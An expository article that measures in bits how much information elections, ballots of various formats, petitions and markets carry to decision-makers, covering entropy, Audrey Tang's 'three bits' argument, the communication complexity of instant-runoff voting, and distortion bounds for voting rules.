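# Estimating the information bandwidth of democratic, market and bureaucratic feedback channels

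## What does it mean to count the bits people send to decision-makers?

A feedback channel is a route by which people's wishes or circumstances reach those who make decisions affecting them. Elections are the most familiar example, and others include petitions, opinion polls, purchases, market prices and the reports a local office sends to its ministry. These channels differ enormously in how much information they can carry and how fast. Engineers have measured such differences in bits since the 1940s, when they devised the unit for telegraph and telephone lines. Counting bits in politics and markets gives rough estimates at best, but it helps distinguish several things that people confuse when they complain that a government does not listen.

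Democratic, market and bureaucratic channels differ in where they combine information. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) observes that the information a society needs for a collective decision nearly always starts out scattered across its population, but the work of combining it can be done in one place or spread across the population. In an election, a central commission gathers the votes and applies a fixed rule. In an idealised market, prices emerge from trades between buyers and sellers, and no central body gathers the information. A bureaucracy lies in between, since lower offices settle routine matters and pass reports up through layers to people who see more of the whole and less of the detail.

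Trading programs, advertising auctions and the software that ranks posts in a feed now make decisions too, much faster than any electorate. The bits people send can be compared with the number of decisions these machines make, but the ratio rests on several uncertain estimates. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large AI models are not intelligent agents but a way for societies to process information, as markets, bureaucracies and democracies are. On that view, an automated system may carry people's wishes as well as crowd them out, and counting its decisions cannot show which it is doing.

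### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit. Learning which of eight equally likely candidates a voter chose gives three bits, because three yes-or-no questions can identify the candidate by halving the list from eight to four to two to one. In general, identifying one of M equally likely possibilities takes log₂ M bits, so doubling the number of possibilities adds only one bit.

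Real possibilities are seldom equally likely. Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, dealt with this by averaging. An outcome with probability p yields log₂(1/p) bits when it occurs, so rare outcomes yield more than common ones. The entropy H of a message is the average of these amounts, each weighted by its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

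Entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when all M possibilities are equally likely, and it is zero when one of them is certain.

If two of the eight candidates instead get 48% of the vote each and the other six share the remaining 4% equally, a vote for one of the leaders yields about 1.06 bits. A vote for one of the other six, each of whom gets one vote in 150, yields about 7.23 bits, but such votes are so rare that they raise the average only to about 1.3 bits (0.96 × 1.06 + 0.04 × 7.23). That is less than half of the 3 bits a vote would carry if all eight candidates were equally likely to receive it.

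The number of bits a message carries also depends on what the receiver already knows. Shannon's example was a machine that calculates the digits of π. Its output has zero entropy however long it runs, because the receiver could build a second machine and get the same digits without any transmission. Similarly, a campaign that keeps a good file on a lifelong party loyalist learns little from her vote. Dependence between votes also matters. The entropy of two votes together equals the sum of their separate entropies only if the votes are independent. Otherwise it is smaller, so a household that always votes as a block sends fewer bits than its members would if they voted independently.

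### Mutual information, capacity and latency

Messages go astray. Shannon imagined a line carrying 1,000 binary symbols a second, zeros and ones equally often, on which noise flips one symbol in a hundred. It is tempting to say that 990 bits a second get through. The right figure is about 919, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. Now raise the noise until what arrives has nothing to do with what left. Half of the symbols still match by luck, yet the line transmits nothing, and a coin tossed at the receiving end would do as well. The measure that handles both cases is what people now call mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

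$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Mutual information is the uncertainty about X before seeing Y, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A minister who never opens a letter may still side with the letter-writers on about half of a series of yes-or-no questions by chance, so agreement alone does not show communication. Mutual information does not establish cause either, because a vote and a decision can share information when the voter and the minister both reacted to the same headline.

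Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Shannon defined it as the maximum of the mutual information over all possible sources. His simplest case is a teletype with 32 symbols, each representing five bits. At n symbols a second, its capacity is 5n bits a second, but the actual rate may be far lower, depending on what the source sends.

A feedback channel's rate, in bits per second or per year, doesn't measure its latency, which is the delay between a change in what people want and the moment the channel can transmit it. A three-bit vote every four years and a one-bit vote every sixteen months both come to 0.75 bits a year. But a citizen who changes her mind the day after polling waits almost four years to vote again in the first system and almost sixteen months in the second.

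### From capacity to decision

Much of the confusion about political bandwidth comes from mixing up four quantities: how much information a channel could carry, how much people send, how much the receiver reads, and how much changes the decision. Suppose 100,000 people vote independently in the lopsided eight-candidate race above, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

| Quantity | In this election | Bits |
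|---|---|---|
| What the channel could carry | 100,000 ballots at 3 bits each | 300,000 |
| What people send | 100,000 votes at about 1.3 bits each | about 131,000 |
| What the receiver reads | eight vote totals | at most about 104 |
| What changes the decision | the name of the winner | about 1 |

The 104 bits come from the roughly 2¹⁰⁴ ways to divide 100,000 votes among eight candidates. The last figure is one bit because the race is effectively between two evenly matched candidates.

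The drop from 131,000 bits to 104 is not a serious loss, because nearly all of the missing bits record who cast which vote, which a secret ballot is meant to hide. The drop from 104 to one is more debatable, since the totals also show the margin and how the minor candidates fared, and a winner may well take notice of both. A single ballot gives far less than one bit of information about the result. If three people vote yes or no by tossing coins and the majority decides, knowing one ballot raises the chance of guessing the result from 1/2 to 3/4, which amounts to 0.19 bits. With 101 voters, one ballot gives less than 0.005 bits, although all the ballots together still determine the result completely.

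Some counting rules lose information that voters might have wanted to keep. *Critical noise can make the minority candidate win* (2017) uses mutual information to study electoral systems that merge each region's votes into one result before adding up the regions, as US presidential elections largely do. In its simulations, the information that survives this merging falls steeply towards zero once random noise in people's opinions passes a critical level. The candidate with fewer votes can then win, which by the paper's count has happened in about 7% of US presidential elections. The model is a physicist's simplification, and nobody knows quite where a real electorate lies on its noise scale, but merging votes within groups loses information regardless of these details.

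Every valid vote in an election is counted, but there is no guarantee that anyone will read a written submission. A thousand-word letter carries more than 10,000 bits, even on Shannon's estimate that about half of written English is redundant. That is thousands of times more than a vote for a single candidate, but the letter contributes nothing to the decision if nobody reads it or a summary of it. *Citizen Participation and Machine Learning for a Better Democracy* (2021) describes mass consultations whose results are too large and complex for policymakers to make sense of. It connects the problem to Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that limits on how much information people can process also limit how well they can choose.

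### Audrey Tang's three bits

The popular form of the idea comes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Tang describes democracy as a communication technology with a latency and a bandwidth, meaning how much information each citizen can pass to the community and into decisions. By Tang's count, a referendum carries one bit and a mayoral race with four plausible candidates carries two. In an often-repeated example about national elections, a citizen who votes once every four years among eight candidates uploads three bits in that time. A referendum on five propositions adds up to five bits. Tang argues that citizens have a fast download but very little upload, because the resulting decisions reach everybody quickly.

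On this argument, the shortage matters most when events move faster than elections. During a pandemic or a wave of AI-generated scams, a government needs to know what is happening every day, or even every hour, and a chance to correct course every four years comes too late. Tang proposes "continuous democracy", in which people can start or join petitions, participatory budgets and public hackathons at any time. Tang says one round of engagement on Taiwan's official participation platform takes between a week and 60 days. Even if each round carried only one bit, someone who took part in a round every 60 days would send about six bits a year, compared with 0.75 from a three-bit vote every four years. Tang (2025) told the Oxford Union that Taiwan, which democratised as the web was spreading, came to see democracy as a technology that could be upgraded every other month or so.

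Tang (2026), in *Democratization*, calls present-day democracy a "low-bandwidth technology" and asks how AI could increase the bandwidth of human listening, with the machines placed inside human processes of coordination rather than the other way round. At a conference in Madrid in May 2026, Tang argued that language models now let governments listen at the scale at which they broadcast (GovInsider, *Taiwan’s first digital minister on building a trustworthy public system*). This is called "broad listening" on the podcast that Graham transcribes in *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*.

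Tang calculates the most information a ballot could carry. The word "plausible" in the mayoral example partly concedes this, because if only two of the eight names are plausible, the vote carries closer to 1.3 bits than to three. Likewise, in the five-question referendum, a question to which 90% of voters answer yes yields less than half a bit, and if everyone follows one of two equally strong party lines, the whole ballot yields one bit. These corrections reduce the estimated upload, which strengthens Tang's complaint.

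Counting only votes understates the upload, because governments also receive opinion polls, letters, donations, visits from lobbyists and signals from bond yields. An official who wanted prompt and detailed news of public opinion would commission a survey long before calling an election. The download has no figure in bits. A new law that applies to 23 million people is one text copied 23 million times, and it seems like a large download because of its reach and force. Tang suggests that people who think of democracy as juries and ballots worry about representativeness, while thinking in terms of bandwidth opens up more designs to try. It does, but representativeness is still a concern, since a channel can gain many bits from a small and unusual group of enthusiasts.

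Tang does not propose to do without elections. *⿻ Voting*, a chapter of Tang's book *Plurality*, written with the economist Glen Weyl, acknowledges that votes carry very little information about what voters think. But it values voting because it lets a large and varied group reach a definite decision fairly quickly and cheaply, and can include more people than richer kinds of discussion do. The chapter also notes that voters can only express preferences about decisions that some other process has already posed. Tang told the Oxford Union that the one thing broad listening needs is a partner in authority who agrees to respond to the results point by point.

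## How many bits does a ballot carry?

Tang's three bits are the maximum for a ballot on which the voter marks one of eight names. Other ballots can hold far more, such as about 60 bits for a full ranking of 20 candidates. Voters seldom use all of that capacity, and the result may depend on only part of what they write.

### The most each format can carry

The number of bits a ballot can carry is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ballots the counting rule can distinguish. Frank (2011), in *Information and Representation in Computational Social Choice*, treats two ballots as equivalent if swapping one for the other could never change the result, however everyone else votes. If a voter ranks eight candidates but the rule counts only first places, the ballot carries at most three bits.

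With m candidates, a single-choice (plurality) ballot has m possibilities and carries at most log₂ m bits. On an approval ballot, the voter marks yes or no for each candidate, which gives 2ᵐ possibilities, or m bits. (Approving everybody has the same effect as approving nobody, so the exact figure is slightly lower.) A full ranking has m options for first place, m − 1 for second and so on, giving m! possible orders, or log₂ m! bits. If voters may stop after ranking one, two or three candidates, there are m + m(m − 1) + m(m − 1)(m − 2) possible ballots. If voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, there are 6ᵐ possibilities, or about 2.58 bits per candidate. A referendum carries one bit per yes-or-no question, or about 1.58 if a blank counts as a third answer.

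| Ballot | Maximum bits, m = 3 | m = 8 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Approval | 3.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Ranking of up to three names | 3.2 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| Full ranking | 2.6 | 15.3 | 61.1 |
| Scores from 0 to 5 | 7.8 | 20.7 | 51.7 |
| Referendum with m questions | 3.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |

With three candidates, an optional ranking can carry more bits than a compulsory one because the voter also chooses where to stop. Ranking two of the three candidates determines the third's place, so the optional ranking allows nine distinct ballots, not 15. With 20 candidates, a full ranking can carry more bits than a score ballot because six score levels can't give 20 candidates different scores, though few voters know 20 candidates well enough to use either.

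### Ballots as people cast them

In the 2024 US presidential election, Donald Trump received 49.8% of the vote and Kamala Harris 48.3%, according to Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump’s Victory in 2024*. If the remaining 1.9% count as a single third option, the entropy is about 1.12 bits per ballot.

Much of that was predictable. Pew surveyed the same people after successive elections and checked official records to see whether they had voted. Of those who backed Trump in 2020, 85% did so again, 3% switched to Harris and 11% did not vote. Of Joe Biden's voters, 79% chose Harris, 5% chose Trump and 15% did not vote. To someone who knew the earlier vote, a returning Trump voter's ballot therefore carried about 0.30 bits and a returning Biden voter's about 0.41. People who had not voted in 2020 were much harder to predict. *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory,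 a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (Hartig, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that they split 52% to 45% in Trump's favour, so their ballots carried about 1.16 bits each. They made up roughly a sixth of the voters, which puts the overall average at about half a bit. Knowing how people voted last time therefore removes a little more than half of the information in how they vote now.

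These figures are rough because they rest on rounded percentages and on what people told a pollster. A campaign can't look up anyone's past vote, because US voter files record who voted but not for whom. But it can make a good guess from party. Hartig and colleagues describe partisanship and voting preference as highly correlated.

Not voting also carries information. *Between order and disorder* (2012) calculates the entropy of the choice between abstaining, casting a valid vote and casting a blank or spoiled one, and finds values near one bit in many national elections. In the Austrian parliamentary election of 2002, where 81% cast a valid vote, the value was 0.73 bits. US turnout in 2024 was 64%, so whether a citizen voted carried about 0.94 bits, nearly as much as the 1.12 bits carried by the vote itself. Together the two come to 1.66 bits per eligible citizen (0.94 + 0.64 × 1.12). About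 a quarter of eligible Americans have no record of voting in 2020, 2022 or 2024, but the records don't show whether they abstained because they were content, disgusted or ill.

Ranked ballots carry more bits, and Alaska's records make it possible to calculate how many. In August 2022 the state held its first ranked-choice election, to fill a vacant seat in Congress. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) sorts the ballots into nine types, leaving out write-in candidates. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) reprints the totals.

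| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 |

These 188,582 ballots have an entropy of about 2.86 bits each, out of a possible 3.17. First choices alone account for 1.57 bits, and the lower rankings add the other 1.29. The 2.86 bits measure what a stranger would learn from a ballot, and someone who already knew the voter's party would learn less.

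The extra information can also shrink as rankings follow party lines more closely. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) compares the August special election with the regular election that November. In August, 50% of Begich's voters ranked Palin above Peltola and 29% did the reverse. By November, those shares were 67% and 12%. The entropy of a Begich voter's ranking of Palin and Peltola fell from about 1.49 bits to 1.23.

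Some of what voters mark on a ballot is open to dispute. Alaska's November ballot offered five ranks, and some people skipped ranks or gave two candidates the same one. One voter ranked the Libertarian, Chris Bye, first through fourth and Peltola fifth. *Counting by the Book* (2026) discusses 14 ballots that stay in the count to the end under its model of the state's statute. A second model of the rules drops some ballots as inactive after two skipped ranks or a double mark. Following the statute cuts Peltola's final margin by six votes, which did not matter in that race but could in a closer one.

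### How few bits can settle an election?

Entropy measures how much information voters send, while communication complexity measures how much they have to send for the voting rule to produce its winner. A protocol is a plan for questioning voters in which later questions may depend on earlier answers. Communication complexity is the number of bits voters must send under the best protocol in its worst case, which is the set of preferences that requires the most bits. Messages from the centre are not counted because, as de Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) explain in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, the centre is usually a computer and the burden worth measuring falls on voters. As a worst-case measure, communication complexity does not account for how predictable real voters are.

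Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, worked out how the amount of communication required grows with the number of voters, n, and candidates, m. The expressions below ignore constant factors.

| Rule | Who wins | Bits voters must send |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | n log m |
| Bucklin | The candidate who needs the fewest ranks to be on more than half the ballots | nm |
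| Borda | The candidate with the most points, at m − 1 for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on | nm log m |
| Copeland | The candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests | nm log m |

Sending a complete ranking of m candidates takes on the order of m log m bits per voter, and for Borda and Copeland no protocol does much better than collecting every voter's full ranking. Adding a runoff between the top two candidates to a plurality election takes only one more bit per voter, because each voter just reports which finalist they prefer.

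Under Bucklin, voters name their first choice, then their second, and so on until some candidate appears on more than half of the ballots. Each voter may have to name half of the m candidates, at log₂ m bits a name. Conitzer and Sandholm's protocol uses fewer bits when m is large. Each voter sends one bit per candidate, stating whether that candidate is in the top half of her ranking. The centre can then tell whether the winning rank, where a candidate first reaches a majority, lies in the top or bottom half, and it repeats the question for that half only. Each voter's replies take m bits, then m/2, then m/4, and so on, for a total of at most 2m.

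Instant-runoff voting, the rule Alaska uses, was an exception. For n voters and m candidates, Conitzer and Sandholm had a protocol that needed on the order of n(log m)² bits, but they could prove only that on the order of n log m were necessary. For two decades nobody knew whether a protocol using fewer bits existed.

### The 2026 proof for instant-runoff voting

Under instant-runoff voting, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, pass each of that candidate's ballots to the next surviving name on it, and repeat until somebody has a majority. The known protocol follows the same steps, starting with every voter naming a favourite, which takes n log₂ m bits. After each elimination, the centre asks only the eliminated candidate's supporters to name their favourite among those left.

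The saving comes from the small number of people the centre must contact each time. When j candidates remain, the weakest has at most n/j supporters, because the lowest score cannot exceed the average. Each of those supporters chooses among j − 1 names. The whole election therefore costs at most

$$n\left(\log_2 m + \sum_{j=3}^{m} \frac{\log_2 (j-1)}{j}\right)$$

bits, and the sum grows in proportion to (log m)². Per voter this comes to 1.9 bits with three candidates, 5.2 with eight and 9.7 with 20. Full rankings would take 2.6, 15.3 and 61.1.

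To show that no protocol can do substantially better, de Panafieu and colleagues built a fooling set, a collection of elections that all have the same winner. For any two elections in the set, combining some voters' ballots from one with the remaining voters' ballots from the other can produce a different winner. If two of these elections led to the same exchange of messages, every such mixture would lead to it too, because each voter would give the same answers with either ballot. The centre would then announce the same winner for every mixture, which would be wrong for at least one. Each election in the set therefore needs its own exchange, and distinguishing k exchanges takes at least log₂ k bits.

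Their smallest example has six voters and three candidates, here called A, B and C, with ties going to the earlier letter.

| Voter | Election P | Election Q | P with voter 4 taken from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 2 | A, C, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 4 | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 5 | C, A, B | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 6 | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A |
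| Winner | A | A | C |

In both P and Q, each candidate starts with two first-place votes. C loses the tie-break and is eliminated, its two ballots split evenly between A and B, and A wins the second tie-break. In the mixture, B has only one first-place vote and is eliminated first. That ballot transfers to C, who beats A four to two. P and Q differ only in which voters hold which ballots, and there are 180 such arrangements. Any protocol for this election must therefore use at least log₂ 180, or about 7.5, bits in the worst case.

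The general proof extends this example. It starts from an election in which every possible ranking is equally common, so the tie-break removes the candidates one by one from the last to the first. A ranking then affects the count only through the sequence of candidates it supports, which the paper calls its signature. With five candidates numbered 0 to 4, the rankings 2, 4, 3, 0, 1 and 2, 0, 1, 3, 4 both support candidate 2 and then candidate 0, so a protocol need not distinguish them. The proof replaces all rankings that share a signature with the one that most favours the higher-numbered candidates, so that a small change is enough to overturn the result. The logarithm of the number of ways to distribute these rankings among the voters grows as n(log m)². The number of bits the old protocol sends grows at the same rate, so that protocol is optimal up to a constant factor.

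The number of bits needed falls to the order of n log m if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates stand along a known line, such as left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. When her candidate is eliminated, her next choice must be the nearest remaining candidate on one side or the other, so she sends one bit instead of a name. With 20 candidates, the worst case drops from 9.7 bits per voter to 6.4. In Alaska, with Begich placed between Palin and Peltola, the 8,297 voters who ranked Palin and Peltola as their top two, in either order, don't fit the line. They were a small minority, but sending one bit instead of a name relies on every voter fitting.

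The orders of growth are a poor guide to elections with few candidates. Between four and 16 candidates, (log₂ m)² is larger than m, so the orders of growth do not show whether Bucklin or instant-runoff voting requires fewer bits with eight candidates. De Panafieu and colleagues suggest calculating the exact number of bits for small numbers of candidates. They recommend the protocol for small or low-stakes votes, but accept that it is unrealistic for large political elections because voters would have to stay online or return whenever their candidate was eliminated.

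Governments that use the rule collect all the rankings at once, but the count uses only some of them. In Alaska's August election, officials eliminated Begich first and turned to the second choices on his 53,810 ballots. The lower rankings on the other 134,772 ballots were not used. By the entropy figures above, those unused rankings held about 164,000 of the 540,000 bits. They included the second choices of Palin's voters, who preferred Begich to Peltola by more than nine to one. In head-to-head comparisons across all the ballots, Begich beat Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and also beat Palin, yet Peltola won the seat. Hyman and colleagues defend leaving those rankings out, arguing that supporters of one major candidate need not have a say in the contest between two others.

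### From ballots to totals to a winner

A district rarely needs to forward every ballot to the centre. Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues, in *Compiling the votes of a subelectorate*, define the compilation complexity of a rule as the size of the smallest summary from which the centre can find the winner, whatever the other districts report. For plurality the summary is a list of vote totals, for Borda a list of point totals, and for Copeland the result of every head-to-head contest. Instant-runoff voting needs a much larger summary because the centre can't know in advance who will be eliminated. Frank explains that the centre needs the number of ballots each candidate would hold after every possible set of eliminations. With eight candidates, that is 1,024 numbers.

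The table extends the earlier example of 100,000 voters and eight candidates to other rules.

| Rule | Bits voters send | District's summary | Name of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 300,000 | up to 104 | 3 |
| Instant-runoff | up to 524,000 | up to 17,000 | 3 |
| Borda | up to 1.53 million | up to 136 | 3 |
| Copeland | up to 1.53 million | up to 465 | 3 |

Borda requires many bits from each voter, but a district can summarise its ballots briefly. Instant-runoff voting requires fewer bits from voters if they can answer in rounds, but its summaries are much longer. With 20 candidates, a district would need to report more than ten million totals, and it would do better to send the ballots themselves. Chevaleyre and colleagues stress that if a district can publish its summary in a newspaper, local people can check the local count and anyone can add up the districts. Voters may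 be reluctant to accept a rule whose summary is too long to publish this way.

The summary also gets shorter as the count nears its end. Xia and Conitzer's *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules* gives the example of a plurality race in which one candidate has ten votes, another has three, and four votes are still to come. The second candidate cannot catch up, so officials can record the three as five without changing the result, then subtract five from both totals, leaving five and zero. When no votes remain, officials need to report only the winner, which takes log₂ m bits for m candidates, or three bits for eight.

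Collecting 300,000 bits to produce three is not wasteful, because the preferences that decide the result are spread across 100,000 voters. Whether a rule that collects more bits per voter chooses better depends on what the bits are about.

### What margins tell politicians

How much vote shares matter depends first on the constitution. Hosp and Vora (2008), in *An information-theoretic model of voting systems*, model an election as a channel from ballots to a published tally. They point out that the shares are important under proportional representation, while the exact votes matter less in a first-past-the-post race if the margin is sufficient. There are about 26 billion ways to divide 100 seats among eight parties, so the result of a proportional election can carry up to 35 bits, compared with three for a single-winner race among the same parties.

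Politicians see the margin even where only the winner takes office. If polls had left the lead anywhere within a ten-point band, and nobody cares about differences smaller than a point, the final figure adds about 3.3 bits. By comparison, the winner's name carries about 3 bits in an open race with eight candidates and at most 1 bit in a race with two.

A margin is hard to act on, though, because different causes can produce the same number. Biden won by 4.4 points in 2020 and Trump by 1.5 in 2024. Between the two elections, some voters switched sides, others stopped voting and others started, and a party trying to win back votes would treat each group differently. The totals don't show how large each group was. Pew Research Center could estimate this only because it had followed about 9,000 individuals.

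Ranked ballots give politicians and voters more information. By September 2022, Graham-Squire and McCune had published an analysis showing that Begich would have beaten Peltola head to head, and some observers wondered whether Republicans would switch from Palin to Begich in the November election. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* reports that Begich was again eliminated before Palin, who again lost to Peltola.

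## Do ballots that carry more bits lead to better decisions?

Alaska's ranked ballots showed that more voters preferred Begich to Peltola than the reverse, but not how strongly they held those preferences. A ballot can carry many bits and still omit the ones that would change the choice. Computer scientists who study voting call the resulting loss "distortion", and they have worked out how it falls as voters send more bits. How far it falls depends heavily on what information the ballot collects.

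### What a vote for one name hides

Suppose 100 people vote on which of three sites should get a clinic. Each voter could divide 100 points among the sites according to how much she wants each one, but she can mark only her favourite on the ballot.

| Voters | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 34 each | 33 each | 33 each |
| 35 people | 0 | 100 each | 0 |
| 25 people | 0 | 49 each | 51 each |
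| Total points | 1,360 | 6,045 | 2,595 |

Site A wins with 40 votes, although its supporters barely care and site B has 4.4 times as many points. The ballots would be the same if those 40 people wanted only A and the other 60 were almost indifferent, but A would then be the right choice.

The distortion of a voting rule is the worst ratio of this kind that can occur. Let W(a, v) be the social welfare of candidate a, meaning the total value that voters with preferences v place on a, and let f(v) be the candidate the rule elects. Then

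$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_v \frac{\max_a W(a, v)}{W(f(v), v)}$$

A voting rule with a distortion of 1 always elects the best candidate, while one with a distortion of 4 may elect a candidate worth only a quarter as much. In *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) show that when two candidates tie, the one elected may be worth only a third as much as the other. This can happen when the winner's supporters value both candidates almost equally while the loser's supporters value only their own. A ranked ballot can't help, because ranking two candidates gives the same one bit of information as choosing one.

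With m candidates, plurality has a distortion of at most m², or 400 when there are 20 candidates. At least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them gives her favourite at least 1/m of her points, so the winner gets at least 1/m² of all the points.

Full rankings do little to improve on this. Suppose 18 of 20 candidates get equal shares of the first places, the other two, X and Y, each come second on half of the ballots, and the rule elects one of the 18 whose supporters rank X second. Those supporters may value all 20 candidates equally, while the voters who rank Y second may value Y as much as their favourite and the others not at all. Everyone else may value only their first choice. Y is then worth 91 times as much as the winner, a distortion of 91. Electing X or Y is no safer, because the winner is worth nothing if every voter values only their first choice. So although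 a ranking of 20 candidates carries 61 bits, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 91.

### How many bits buy how much

In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) asked how low distortion can go if each voter may send only a given number of bits but the designer may choose any question. They treated a question as dividing all possible preferences into groups, with each voter reporting which group hers belong to.

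A ballot that carries fewer than log₂ m bits, the capacity of a single-choice ballot, guarantees nothing about the outcome. With fewer than m possible answers, there must be two candidates, X and Y, such that voters who want only X give the same answer as voters who want only Y. If everybody gives that answer, the rule may elect somebody whom no voter wants. At exactly log₂ m bits, no question improves on plurality's by more than a constant factor.

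One more bit makes a large difference. Each voter names her favourite and says whether she would give it more than 1/√m of her points. With three sites (m = 3), that threshold is 58 out of 100. A "no" counts as 58 points for the favourite and a "yes" as 100. In the clinic vote, A gets about 2,300 points, B gets 3,500 and C about 1,450, so B wins. Finer levels of strength improve the guarantee further, as these figures for 20 candidates show.

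| What the ballot asks | Bits per voter | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 4.3 | at most 400 |
| Favourite, with strength in two levels | 5.3 | at most 90 |
| Favourite, with strength in four levels | 6.3 | at most 43 |
| Favourite, with strength in eight levels | 7.3 | at most 30 |
| Full ranking | 61.1 | at least 91 |

To get lower distortion, voters have to provide information about more candidates. Under the 2019 rule, each voter lists her top few candidates and gives a rough value for each. The rule reaches a distortion of d with about m/d bits per voter, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper also proved that some minimum number of bits is necessary, using a puzzle from communication complexity. In the puzzle, t players each hold a set of items drawn from m, and must determine whether their sets are entirely separate or share exactly one item. Earlier work showed that this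 takes on the order of m/t bits in total. If each player votes as someone who values only the items in her set, a shared item is worth far more than any other, and a rule with low distortion will find it. The votes must therefore carry enough bits to solve the puzzle.

*Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, 2020) closed the gap left by that argument. The table gives the order of growth in bits per voter, again without logarithmic factors.

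| Question put to all voters | Necessary (2019) | Sufficient (2019) | Settled (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | m/d² | m/d | m/d |
| Drawn at random | m/d³ | m/d | m/d³ |

In the second row, the organisers choose one question at random and put it to everyone. For example, they might pick a few candidates at random and ask only about those. Accepting twice the distortion halves the bits needed with a fixed question and cuts them to an eighth with a random one. With 1,000 options and a target distortion of 10, the formulas give 100 bits for a fixed question and 1 bit for a random one, although the omitted factors would raise both figures. Random questions stop helping when the target is close to 1, where both kinds need on the order of m bits.

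An even larger gain is possible with the ordinary single-choice ballot. Mandal and colleagues describe an earlier scheme by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each voter picks a candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to how much she values each one. In the clinic vote, each of the 25 people in the last row would have a 49% chance of voting for B. The expected totals would be about 14 votes for A, 60 for B and 26 for C, which match the points. As the electorate grows, the distortion approaches 1. The ballot carries no more bits than under plurality, whose distortion can be as high as m². The scheme changes only how voters turn their preferences into a mark, but an electorate seems unlikely to agree to it.

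### Voters and candidates as points in a space

Political preferences are usually less arbitrary than these worst cases. A common assumption is that voters and candidates are points in a space of opinions and that each voter prefers candidates nearer to her. Distortion is then the winner's total distance to all voters divided by the lowest total distance of any candidate. Under this assumption, the best rule that doesn't use chance guarantees a distortion of at most 3 when ballots are full rankings.

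Shorter ballots do much worse. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, proved that if voters report only k positions of a ranking of m candidates, distortion is at least

$$\frac{2m-k}{k}$$

With a single-choice ballot, loss can arise when similar candidates split the vote. Suppose 20 candidates get 5% of the vote each and the tie-break elects Smith. The other 19 candidates and all their voters could be at a single point, with Smith's voters halfway between that point and Smith. If Smith is two units from that point, voters are on average 1.95 units from Smith and 0.05 from each of the other candidates, a ratio of 39. Full rankings would have shown that 95% of voters put Smith last.

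With the top three names, the bound is still 12.3. Kempe also showed that if every voter sends b bits about her ranking in one round, using the same code, distortion is at least (2m − 4)/b − 1, whatever the code. For a five-bit ballot with 20 candidates, that is 6.2. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) gives a guaranteed upper bound of 6m/k + 1 when voters rank their top k, so ranking half of the candidates is enough to keep distortion at 13 or below, however many candidates there are.

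Kempe's bound assumes a single round of voting, and further rounds greatly reduce the number of bits needed. Under Plurality Veto, each candidate starts with one point per first-place vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those with points left, and the last candidate with points wins. The 95% would immediately remove Smith's points. The rule achieves the same distortion of 3 as full rankings while each voter names only two candidates, but voters must act one after another, so 100,000 voters would need 100,000 turns.

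Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, found a compromise that works like a knockout tournament. Voters first name a favourite, and the protocol sorts those favourites into small groups. Voters whose favourite is in a group rank that group's candidates, one winner advances, and the process repeats among the winners. Each extra level adds at most 2 to the distortion. For 20 candidates, the options compare as follows.

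| Procedure | Rounds | Most bits per voter | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite | 1 | 4.3 | at least 39 |
| Top three names | 1 | 12.7 | at least 12.3 |
| Full ranking | 1 | 61.1 | 3 |
| Knockout in groups of up to five | 3 | 18.1 | at most 5 |
| Knockout in groups of up to three | 4 | 12.1 | at most 7 |
| Plurality Veto, one voter at a time | about one per voter | 8.6 | 3 |

The top-three ballot and the four-round knockout use about the same number of bits, but the knockout uses them on candidates who are still in contention.

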